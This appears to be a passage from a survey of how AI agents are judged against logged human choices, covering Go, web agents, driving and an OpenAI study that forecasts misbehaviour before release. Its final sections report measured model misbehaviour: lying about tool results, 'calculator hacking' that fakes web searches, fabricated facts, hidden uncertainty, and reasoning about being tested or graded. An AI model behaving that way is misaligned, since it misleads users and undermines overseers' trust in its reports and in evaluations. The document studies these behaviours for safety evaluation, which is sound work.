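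One measure compares citations by dividing the number of sources two documents share by the number of distinct sources they cite between them. Two documents with 30 sources each and 10 in common score 10 / 50, or 20%. Each human document gets its score from the closest agent document, and each agent document from the closest human one.

The other measure splits an idea into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. For each human paper, a judge model checks whether any of the five most similar proposals matches it on each part. A match counts for more on parts where human papers rarely match each other. For example, 43% of human papers on machine learning systems had the same motivation as a similar human paper, but only 4% had the same approach, so a matching approach has almost four times the weight of a matching motivation.

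The researchers then scored the 2026 papers against one another in the same way. The human papers matched each other only 16% to 21% on citations and 11% to 14% on ideas, so an agent with a raw idea score of 12% would be about as close to the human papers as they are to each other. The agents averaged only 26% of this human level on citations and 18% on ideas. The highest visible idea score in machine learning systems was 5.95%, or 44% of the human level in that field.

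This comparison favors the human papers in two ways. People writing in the summer of 2026 could respond to work from earlier that year, which the agents couldn't see. The human collections were also larger, with 1,136 to 5,188 papers per area, so each human paper had more chances of a close match. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of size by expanding some groups of proposals to as many documents as the human collection. Matching increased slightly and then leveled off well below the human level, so size explains only a small part of the gap.

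Zhong and colleagues used a judge from outside the six models' families and checked it against human annotators. They also asked 11 reviewers to rate 192 proposals and papers without knowing who wrote them. On a scale from 0 to 100, the reviewers rated the proposals' chance of success 15 points below that of human papers when the ideas matched and 26 points below when they didn't. Zhong and colleagues infer that the unmatched proposals are mostly weaker ideas, not good directions that people have overlooked.

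The review only partially supports that conclusion. The proposals' overall ratings were 11 points below those of human papers in both groups. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the reviewers could only predict their success. The reviewers also labeled 86% of the proposals as AI-written, compared with 39% of the papers, so they may often have guessed the source. Llama 4 Scout's ideas matched human papers most often but received the lowest ratings.

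### Stable disagreement and unstable choices

An agent can disagree with a person because it consistently prefers something else, or because its choice changes for trivial reasons. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) distinguish these two causes. They gave models the goal and main results of each of 19 machine learning papers. The models then chose between a direction for future work that the paper's authors had recommended and one from a similar paper.

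Each of the 80 pairs appeared twice, with the options in opposite orders. A pair counted as *author alignment* if the model chose the authors' direction both times, *stable divergence* if it chose the other direction both times, and *unstable choice* if its choice depended on the order. A model that chose at random would average 25%, 25% and 50%, respectively.

The order of the options can strongly affect which one a model chooses. In an earlier version with three options, Qwen3 Max chose the authors' direction 26% of the time when it was listed first and 69% when it was listed last.

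The last column of the table shows the agreement rate an evaluator would get on average by showing each pair in only one order. It equals author alignment plus half of the unstable choices, because an unstable choice matches the authors' direction in exactly one of the two orders.

| Model | Author alignment | Stable divergence | Unstable choice | Agreement in one order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 76% |
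| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 26.2% | 18.8% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 21.2% | 28.7% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0% | 36.2% | 13.8% | 57% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% | 55% |

GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 would have the same agreement rate if each pair were shown in only one order. But GPT-5.2 Pro usually kept the same preference when the order was reversed, while Haiku changed its answer more than twice as often. With only 80 pairs from 19 papers, smaller differences between models could be due to chance.

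Most of the stable divergences seem to reflect real preferences. Trehan and Chopra repeated all 169 with slightly different instructions, and the models kept 67% to 81% of their choices, depending on the change. When asked to predict what the authors would choose, the models that could still be tested kept 73% of their choices and switched to the authors' direction in only 7% of cases.

Ten people also answered a sample of 23 pairs, each in a single order. When they gave an answer, they chose the authors' direction 61% of the time. Several models had similar rates when pairs were shown in one order, so a rate in the low sixties is not obviously poor. Trehan and Chopra don't directly compare people with models, and the comparison is rough because people saw fewer pairs and most weren't experienced researchers.

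A rule that involves no judgment about which research is worth doing would have agreed with the authors more often than any model did. In 64 of the 80 pairs, the authors' direction was more similar in wording and meaning to the project description, so always choosing the more similar option would give 80% agreement.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted and rewrote the directions and filtered the alternatives, so its tendencies may have affected the questions, though no model judge scored the answers. The researchers reviewed the questions by hand but acknowledge that this check was limited. They avoid calling author alignment "accuracy" because the alternative came from a real paper and could be the better direction.

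An evaluator can carry out the alternatives instead of using the authors' choice as the reference. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), agents proposed five small experiments at a time and ranked them, and other agents then attempted all 415. Three model auditors judged the results. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favorite more often than a random pick would be, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the experiment the agent had proposed first.

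## What agreement says about the quality of decisions

An agreement rate shows how often an agent departs from what people did, but not whether the departures help or hurt. A formula from reinforcement learning expresses the difference between an agent's overall results and a person's as a sum of gains and losses at individual decisions.

### The performance-difference identity

Suppose an agent and a person each play many complete games against the same opponents. Let V_e be the agent's average result and V_b the person's. The *performance-difference identity* is

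V_e − V_b = Σₕ d_e(h) Σₐ [π_e(a | h) − π_b(a | h)] Q_b(h, a)

Here d_e(h) is the probability that the agent reaches history h, and Q_b(h, a) is the value of action a when the person makes every later decision. In words, the agent's gain over the person is the sum, over the situations the agent reaches, of how much better its action is than the person's. *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (2026) gives the identity in this form. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits it to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002).

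One way to prove it is to hand the game over to the agent one decision at a time.

1. Let the agent make the first k decisions of every game and the person make the rest, and call the average result W_k. Then W₀ is the person's average, and W_T is the agent's, where T is the number of decisions.
2. Going from W_k to W_k₊₁ changes who makes a single decision. The agent has made every earlier decision, so the game is in a situation the agent reached. The person makes every later one, so Q_b gives the value of each action.
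3. Adding up these changes from the first decision to the last gives the whole difference between W₀ and W_T.

The *advantage* of action a, Q_b(h, a) − V_b(h), is how much it gains over the person's average result from the same point. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) states the identity in terms of advantages, for problems where later rewards count for less.

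If the person always makes the same choice in a given situation, that choice has an advantage of zero. Moments when the agent agrees with the person therefore add nothing to the difference in their results, which comes entirely from how much better or worse the agent's choices are when they disagree.

The rule still holds on average even though people aren't that consistent. Suppose a person makes a choice worth 10 points 70% of the time and one worth nothing the other 30%, for an average of 7. An agent that always makes the better choice averages 10, a gain of 3. In a log of many such moments, the agent gains nothing at the 70% where it agrees with the person and 10 points at the 30% where it doesn't, which also averages 3.

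Now consider two agents that each make 40 decisions in a game:

| | Agrees with the person | Departures | Average gain per departure | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 36 of 40 (90%) | 4 | −5 points | −20 points |
| Second agent | 24 of 40 (60%) | 16 | +0.5 points | +8 points |

The first agent has a much higher agreement rate and does 28 points worse.

Agreement limits how far an agent's result can be from the person's. If no single decision can gain or lose more than 5 points, an agent that agrees on 36 of 40 decisions must finish within 20 points of the person. An agent that agrees on 24 could finish up to 80 points ahead or behind. High agreement is therefore some evidence that an agent will perform about as well as the person, provided that no single decision can be disastrous and that the agent agrees equally often in the situations its own decisions lead to.

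### Why a sum over human states is only approximate

The identity adds up gains over the situations the agent reaches. Adding up the same gains over a log can give the wrong total, because the log contains the situations the person reached.

Suppose again that the camera seller always splits the difference. The person opens at $800, the seller counters at $900, and they settle at $850. The agent opens at $700, the seller counters at $850, and the agent accepts. Both buyers pay $850, so the true difference is zero. Suppose also that the person would have settled at $775 if faced with the agent's $850 counteroffer, and that the agent would have settled at $850 if faced with the person's $900 counteroffer.

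| Situations used | Who finishes the negotiation | Gain from opening at $700 | Gain from the next decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | Person | +$75 | −$75 | $0 |
| The person's | Person | +$75 | $0 | +$75 |
| The person's | Agent | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The second row is wrong because the agent makes its mistake right after the seller offers $850, and the seller never makes that offer in the log.

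Kakade and Langford analyzed this kind of sum. They call the average advantage of a new policy, measured in the old policy's situations, the *policy advantage*, written 𝔸. They considered a mixture that follows the new policy with probability α at each decision and the old one otherwise, and proved that its gain is at least

α / (1 − γ) × [𝔸 − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α))]

where ε is the new policy's largest average gain or loss in any one situation. The discount factor γ makes each reward count slightly less than the one before. With γ = 0.975, the policy looks ahead about 40 decisions.

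A positive policy advantage guarantees an improvement if α is small enough. If γ is 0.975 and 𝔸 is half of ε, which is a large average advantage, the guarantee holds only when the new policy makes fewer than about 1 in 117 decisions. When γ is at least one half, the formula never guarantees an improvement for a new policy that makes every decision. This is a worst case, and many agents will do much better, but an agent can look good at every logged moment and still do worse than the person over a whole game.

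The table's third row gives the right total because it uses a second version of the identity, which appears in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*. In the present notation it is

V_e − V_b = Σₕ d_b(h) Σₐ [π_e(a | h) − π_b(a | h)] Q_e(h, a)

Here d_b(h) is the probability that the person reaches history h, and Q_e(h, a) is the average result when action a is taken at h and the agent finishes from there. This sum over human situations is exact. An evaluator can estimate it by branching from each logged moment, taking the agent's action in one branch and the person's in the other, and having the agent finish both. For the estimate to be accurate, the logged moments have to be representative of complete games, and the counterparts have to respond realistically.

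### Go programs that predicted experts and lost

A program can predict experts' moves better than another program and still lose to it. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. For comparison, the researchers trained a network with the same design to predict the moves in amateur games. They then measured how often each network's first choice matched a professional's move, and how accurately it predicted the winner of professional games.

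| Network | Same move as the professional | Squared error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games for 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught for 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Larger network, self-taught for 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-taught player beat the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

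The agreement rates describe the networks alone, but in the matches each network guided a search through possible continuations. Search raised the larger network's Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, from 3,055 to 5,185. The self-taught network's better predictions of who was winning probably helped it too, because the search uses them to judge positions. The experiment therefore shows that the network with the higher agreement rate produced the weaker player, but not that the self-taught network would choose better moves without search.

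In a second experiment, Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games, and playing strength and accuracy at predicting professional moves did not always rise together. A newer type of network predicted the moves more accurately and added more than 600 Elo points. Using one network instead of two to choose moves and predict the winner added about another 600 points but made move prediction slightly less accurate. Under the usual Elo formula, a player with a 600-point advantage is expected to score about 97%.

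The original AlphaGo paper, Silver (2016), had already separated the goal of predicting human moves from the goal of winning. After the network learned from human games, its developers used self-play to train it to win "rather than maximizing predictive accuracy".

Some of AlphaGo Zero's departures from human play were probably improvements. It discovered several of the corner sequences that professionals use, then came to favor variations that nobody had known. Each of these variations would count as a failure if its play were scored by agreement with human moves.

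### Web agents on recorded and live sites

In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) tested web agents on live sites and on recorded human demonstrations from *Mind2Web*. One agent used FLAN-T5-XL, a small model fine-tuned on other demonstrations from that collection. The others used OpenAI's GPT-4, which read each page as text, and GPT-4V, which could also see screenshots, both without this fine-tuning.

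A recorded step counted as correct only if the agent chose the same page element as the person and performed the same operation on it.

| Agent | Recorded steps, new tasks | Recorded steps, new websites | Recorded steps, new subject areas | Whole recorded tasks | Live tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 53.5% | 41.1% | 38.9% | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4 | 32.3% | 27.0% | 29.7% | 1.1% | 13.3% |
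| GPT-4V | 40.2% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 3.3% | 37.8% |

FLAN-T5-XL beat GPT-4 on recorded steps in all three test sets, but completed 8 of 90 live tasks to GPT-4's 12. With so few tasks and successes, that reversal is weak evidence. The comparison with GPT-4V is much stronger evidence. FLAN-T5-XL also beat GPT-4V on recorded steps in all three sets, but GPT-4V completed 34 live tasks.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap between recorded and live results largely to tasks that people can complete in several ways, because each recording shows only one. Fine-tuning probably helped FLAN-T5-XL learn which way the annotators tended to choose. It led GPT-4V by 13 percentage points on websites from its training data but by only 2 in new subject areas.

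Allowing one wrong step per task didn't correct the recorded test's ranking of the two agents. FLAN-T5-XL, the weaker agent in live tests, completed 24.4% of the recorded tasks and GPT-4V completed 12.2%, a wider gap than under the stricter scoring.

An agent tested on recorded steps also cannot correct its own mistakes. In one example, GPT-4V identified a phone number in the wrong format and planned an action to fix it, but this ability matters only on a live site.

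### Driving close to the human path

Autonomous-driving researchers distinguish between open-loop and closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, a program receives recorded traffic and plans a path, and the evaluator measures how far that path is from the one the human driver took. The recording continues unchanged, whatever the program planned. In a closed-loop test, the program controls a simulated car, so its decisions affect what it faces next.

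Dauner and colleagues (2023) found in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that how closely a program's planned path matched the human's was a poor guide to how well the program drove in closed loop. One likely reason is that the effect of a deviation depends on the surroundings. Driving half a meter to the left of the human's path is harmless on an empty road but could cause a crash beside a parked truck. Small errors can also add up once the program controls the car.

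*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes a compromise between scoring a driving program only on the recorded path and running a full simulation. Before the test, the method generates images of what the car would see from positions near that path. It scores the program's plans from these positions as well, giving more weight to the positions closest to where the program would probably have driven. This tests whether the program can recover from small errors, but only in the situations that the evaluator generated.

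### Recorded steps that tracked live success

Other studies have found agreement informative. In *OPENCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built AgentNetBench from 100 recordings of people using Windows and Mac computers, averaging about 18 steps per task. They removed redundant actions and listed several acceptable actions for each step. A click is correct if it lands inside a marked area, and typed text only has to be close to the reference. The agent must stop at exactly the right step.

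Models with higher step success also tended to succeed more often on OSWorld-Verified, a set of live computer tasks, with a limit of 15 steps. The relationship roughly followed a power law. The table also includes live results with a 100-step limit.

| Agent | Correct recorded steps | Live tasks, 15-step limit | Live tasks, 100-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
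| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% | 26.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% | 34.8% |

Small differences in step success came with large differences in live success. Between the lowest and highest step scores in the table, live success with 15 steps grew roughly as the 11th or 12th power of step success. This is similar to what we would expect if completing a task took about a dozen correct steps in a row.

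The one reversal involves OpenCUA-7B, which scored higher than OpenAI's agent on the recordings but lower on live tasks. With 15 steps, the live gap was only 1.7 points, which could be due to chance, since OpenCUA-7B's score ranged from 23.1% to 26.2% over three runs. With 100 steps, the gap grew to 4.8 points.

OpenCUA-7B had trained on other recordings from the same collection, which probably raised its step score. It correctly recognized when a task was finished 44.3% of the time, compared with 80.0% for OpenAI's agent. Stopping made up only 7.6% of the recorded actions, so this had little effect on the average. In a live task, however, stopping too early can make the whole task fail even if every earlier step was correct.

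*UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also reports the same ranking on recorded and live tasks, with three agents in Chinese phone apps. The agents matched 77.4%, 82.7% and 84.1% of recorded steps and completed 38.9%, 44.4% and 54.1% of live tasks. This is weaker evidence than the AgentNetBench results, because three agents would rank the same in both tests by chance one time in six. The two better agents had also received further training before the live test.

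All three completed more tasks live, where they could correct their errors, than on the recordings, as Zeng and colleagues point out.

### When agreement is informative

Agreement is most informative when the agent is much weaker than the people in the log. Most of its departures from their choices are then mistakes, so an agent with fewer departures will usually do better. Every agent in the AgentNetBench table completed fewer than a third of the live tasks within 15 steps, while the people recorded knew how to do their own tasks.

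As an agent approaches or passes the human level, more of its departures from human choices are improvements. Suppose people find the best move 60% of the time and make the same tempting mistake the other 40%. An agent that always plays the best move agrees with them 60% of the time. An agent that predicts when people will make the mistake, and makes it too, agrees with them 100% of the time but plays no better than they do. The strong chess engines described earlier similarly match human moves less often than Maia-2 does.

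Agreement is also a less reliable measure of decision quality when several actions are equally good. Suppose there are three such actions, and people choose one of them 80% of the time and the other two 10% each. An agent that chooses evenly among the three makes no mistakes but matches people only a third of the time. Another agent that picks the popular action 75% of the time and makes a serious mistake the other 25% matches people 60% of the time. AgentNetBench reduces this problem by listing several acceptable actions for each step, while the *Mind2Web* recordings list only one.

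Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that recorded and live scores should correlate under a low step limit because an agent has little chance to recover from mistakes, so its first choice at each step largely determines whether it succeeds. With more steps, success depends increasingly on noticing and correcting errors, which recorded steps don't test. That may be why OpenAI's agent gained 5.4 points when the limit rose from 15 to 100 steps, while OpenCUA-7B gained only 2.3.

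A short test with little room for recovery can still mislead if a few moments decide the result, as in the highway game described earlier. Reporting agreement separately for the highest-stakes moments makes this failure easier to see.

Before relying on agreement to compare agents, an evaluator can test several of them both on the log and in live runs. The agents should differ in how they were developed, because agreement may rank versions of one model correctly and still favor a model that has learned the annotators' habits. If the two rankings match, agreement may be enough to screen similar agents. The evaluator should repeat the check when agents become much stronger, since departures from the logged choices that used to be mistakes may now be improvements.

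### Playing out both actions

The most direct way to value an agent's departure from the person's choice is to restore the logged situation, play out each action many times, and compare the results. The evaluator can skip moments where the two chose the same action, because those moments add nothing to the difference.

Small differences take many runs to detect. If both actions win close to half the time, the number of playouts needed for each is approximately

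n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

where p is the win rate and δ is the difference to detect. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, n is about 1,570, so comparing the two actions takes about 3,140 playouts. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 390 playouts per action, and a 2-point difference about 9,800.

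This is feasible for a fast board game but very expensive for a long programming task. Running 120 replays with the Diplomacy protocol described earlier costs less than $10, so 3,140 replays for a single departure would cost up to about $260, and each replay covers only one phase of a game.

Measuring the average value of all departures takes far fewer playouts than measuring each one. About 1,570 departures from different games, with one playout of each action, are usually enough to detect an average difference of 5 points. Giving the two branches the same random events can reduce this number, to about 785 if their results have a correlation of 0.5.

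The evaluator can then estimate the agent's total gain. If a game has 40 decisions, the agent departs from the person at 40% of them, and departures gain 0.5 points on average, the total is 40 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 8 points. This estimates the exact sum described earlier if the human situations are representative and the agent finishes both branches.

The value of an individual departure can depend on who finishes the branches. If a person sacrifices a chess piece to start an attack that the agent can't carry out, the person's move will do badly when the agent finishes the game. This shows that the agent is better off avoiding the sacrifice, but not that the person made a mistake. To find out whether it was a mistake, the evaluator needs people, or a good model of them, to finish both branches.

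### Engines and blind experts

In games such as chess and Go, a strong engine can evaluate both the agent's action and the person's in seconds. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds to choose a move during training. The engine should be considerably stronger than both the agent and the person, or its mistakes may determine which action looks better. Converting its scores into chances of winning also helps, because losing a pawn matters much less to a player who is a queen ahead.

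An engine values each move as if a player of its own strength will finish the game, so a risky move may score well even if neither the agent nor the person could find the difficult moves that have to follow. Adding up engine values over positions from human games also leaves out the mistakes the agent makes in positions it reaches through its own moves.

An evaluator can avoid the second problem by using the agent's own complete games. Applying the identity twice, with the engine as the reference player, gives the difference in results as the person's total loss in their own games minus the agent's total loss in its own games. The loss on each move is the engine's value for the position minus its value for the chosen move. The comparison is exact if the engine's values are accurate and both players face the same opponents.

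Negotiations and research decisions usually have no such engine, but experts can compare the two actions. The experts should see only what the person knew at the time, with the actions in random order and no indication of who chose which or what happened next. They should also be able to call the actions equally good. The evaluator may need to rewrite both actions in the same style to hide their source, since reviewers in *IdeaTaste* labeled most of the AI-written research proposals as AI-written.

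Blind ranking needs fewer observations if the experts have a clear preference. About 195 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that experts prefer one source's actions 60% of the time. Detecting a 55% preference takes about 780. But these comparisons measure how often experts prefer an action, not how much better it is. The second agent in the 40-decision example could win most of the comparisons and still do worse than the person if one of its departures were a disaster. Experts should therefore also estimate how much each choice matters.

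Experts may also underrate good actions that are unfamiliar. Go professionals shown AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences before its victories might well have preferred the standard ones. To check whether expert judgments predict results, an evaluator can play out some of the departures that experts disliked most and some that they liked.

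## Checking predictions from logged conversations against later behaviour

Playouts and expert judgments estimate how good an agent's choices are before anyone relies on the agent. A developer can also use a log to predict how an agent will behave, release the agent, and check the prediction against its later behaviour. OpenAI did this with its chat models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026) and calls the method *deployment simulation*.

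OpenAI wanted to know whether a new model's replies in old conversations predict how often it will misbehave with its own users. The new model takes over from an older model in these conversations, so its replies are compared with its own later behavior rather than with a human's choice.

### Making and checking a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
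2. The new model writes the next reply, using software that resembles the released product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. A grader model labels the replies for each tracked kind of misbehavior. The share it flags is the forecast, which the researchers freeze along with the grader's instructions.
5. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

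The notation r(X → Y) means the rate of some misbehavior when model X replies in conversations from model Y, and r(X) means the rate in X's own conversations after release. For example, r(5.4 → 5.2) is the rate forecast for GPT-5.4 from GPT-5.2's conversations, and r(5.4) is the rate observed after GPT-5.4's release.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 categories, 11 of which were harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine included lying about tool results and "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched the web.

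Using the same grader before and after release makes the rates comparable, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all lies in both samples, the forecast can match the measured rate while both are half the true rate.

The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective, but those for GPT-5.4 were made before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. OpenAI registered a first set before the model's release in March, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, when GPT-5.4 was already public.

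### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The prompts cover nine categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the challenging prompts predicted 7.

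Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the test couldn't predict a change. On the other ten larger changes, the simulation was right nine times and the prompts seven. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the prompts nine. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot, so the simulation's overall figure of 20 out of 27 is a better guide to how far to trust a predicted direction.

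The forecasts were usually close to the actual rates. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. But a high correlation is easy to achieve because some kinds of misbehavior are about a hundred times more common than others in every model. Based on the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

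The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
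| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but that tripled too, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

For the formal test, the researchers scored each forecast p against the share k of real replies that showed the misbehavior:

loss = −[k ln p + (1 − k) ln(1 − p)]

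The simulation had a lower (better) loss than a forecast of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66). The study therefore doesn't support the claim that simulation predicts better than assuming the new model will behave like the old one. A few common categories largely determine the average. The simulation did better than the no-change forecast on lying about tools, but worse by about as much on fabricated facts. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference in average loss.

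Predicting that a category's rate will stay the same works well when the rate changes little. The simulation came closer to the actual rate than this baseline did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

The simulation had a lower average loss than estimates based on the challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this result as confirmatory because they found and corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes. They also corrected a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate that had made the simulation look better against the forecast of no change.

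Simulation can also reveal misbehavior that nobody has thought to measure. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their audit would have caught it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one, fairly common behavior.

### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 reply again in its own conversations, which gives r(5.4 → 5.4). The forecast's total error is then

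r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The ratio of the two simulated rates is the *prefix error*. Both simulations use the same model and software, so only the conversations differ. The ratio of r(5.4 → 5.4) to the real rate, r(5.4), is the *environment error*. The extra run is a control branch, and in a perfect simulation its rate would differ from the real one only by chance.

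The errors multiply, so they can cancel. If using old conversations doubles the estimated rate and simulating the environment halves it, the forecast will be right by luck.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would still have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. Calculator hacking involves a browser tool, so it could easily be sensitive to this difference.

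Prefix error was smaller, probably because people used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in similar ways. Using more recent conversations might reduce it further. For the typical category, misbehavior varied more from week to week under one model than between neighboring models, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation.

### Simulated tools for coding sessions

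Tools make the environment much harder to reproduce. An agent working on code might read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the leaks and deletions that the evaluator is trying to predict.

The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used its coding agent, Codex. They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

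- **The original session.** If the new model runs the same command as the old one, the simulator can return the recorded response. It can also reproduce temporary failures, which matter because unexpected failures often lead to misbehavior. The recording becomes less useful as the new model's path diverges from it.
- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator can run many commands on a copy of the project in a container and return the real output.
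- **A database of past tool calls and responses.** Examples from other sessions show what a given tool's responses normally look like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned without changing anything.

Another GPT-5.4 model judged realism. Given the start of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, it had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four kinds of help. Guessing would give 50%.

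One model's failure to tell the simulated endings from the real ones doesn't show that the simulated responses were correct. A simulated software test might plausibly pass when the real one would have failed. A stronger judge may also notice more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, picked the simulated ending 42% of the time when judging simulations of its own sessions. Better evidence comes from having GPT-5.4 redo its own sessions, where its rates of misbehavior were roughly within the margin of error of the real rates.

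### How often models suspect a test

Models may behave differently when they suspect a test, so the researchers measured GPT-5.2's suspicion in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and searched that reasoning for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how it would be graded or overseen.

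| Source | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench coding tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The classifier seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, so a more realistic handwritten test might do better than those in the table.

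Simulated conversations raised slightly less suspicion than real ones. One reply in an online discussion of the study attributed this to tool errors and other surprises, which can make a model suspect a test and are less common when the evaluator doesn't simulate the tools. Low suspicion may therefore be partly a sign that a simulation has too few of these surprises.

These low rates may not carry over to logs of human decisions, where a chat model has to do something unlike its normal job of answering users, such as finishing a stranger's game of Werewolf. An evaluator can run the same checks on a sample of branches.

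### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private logs, so the study repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

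*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models. Rates measured on WildChat conversations had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to the real one, even though the conversations predate that behavior.

WildChat was much less useful for predicting misbehavior in longer, tool-based work. For six such categories, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. This isn't surprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

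Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which can reveal whether a false statement was deliberate. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Nobody checked these results against how the other companies' models behaved with real users, and an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models.

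### Consent and privacy

OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats and business accounts, automatically removed identifying information, and published only overall rates. These exclusions also limit the forecasts, which cover only people who share their data, and only their conversations without attached files.

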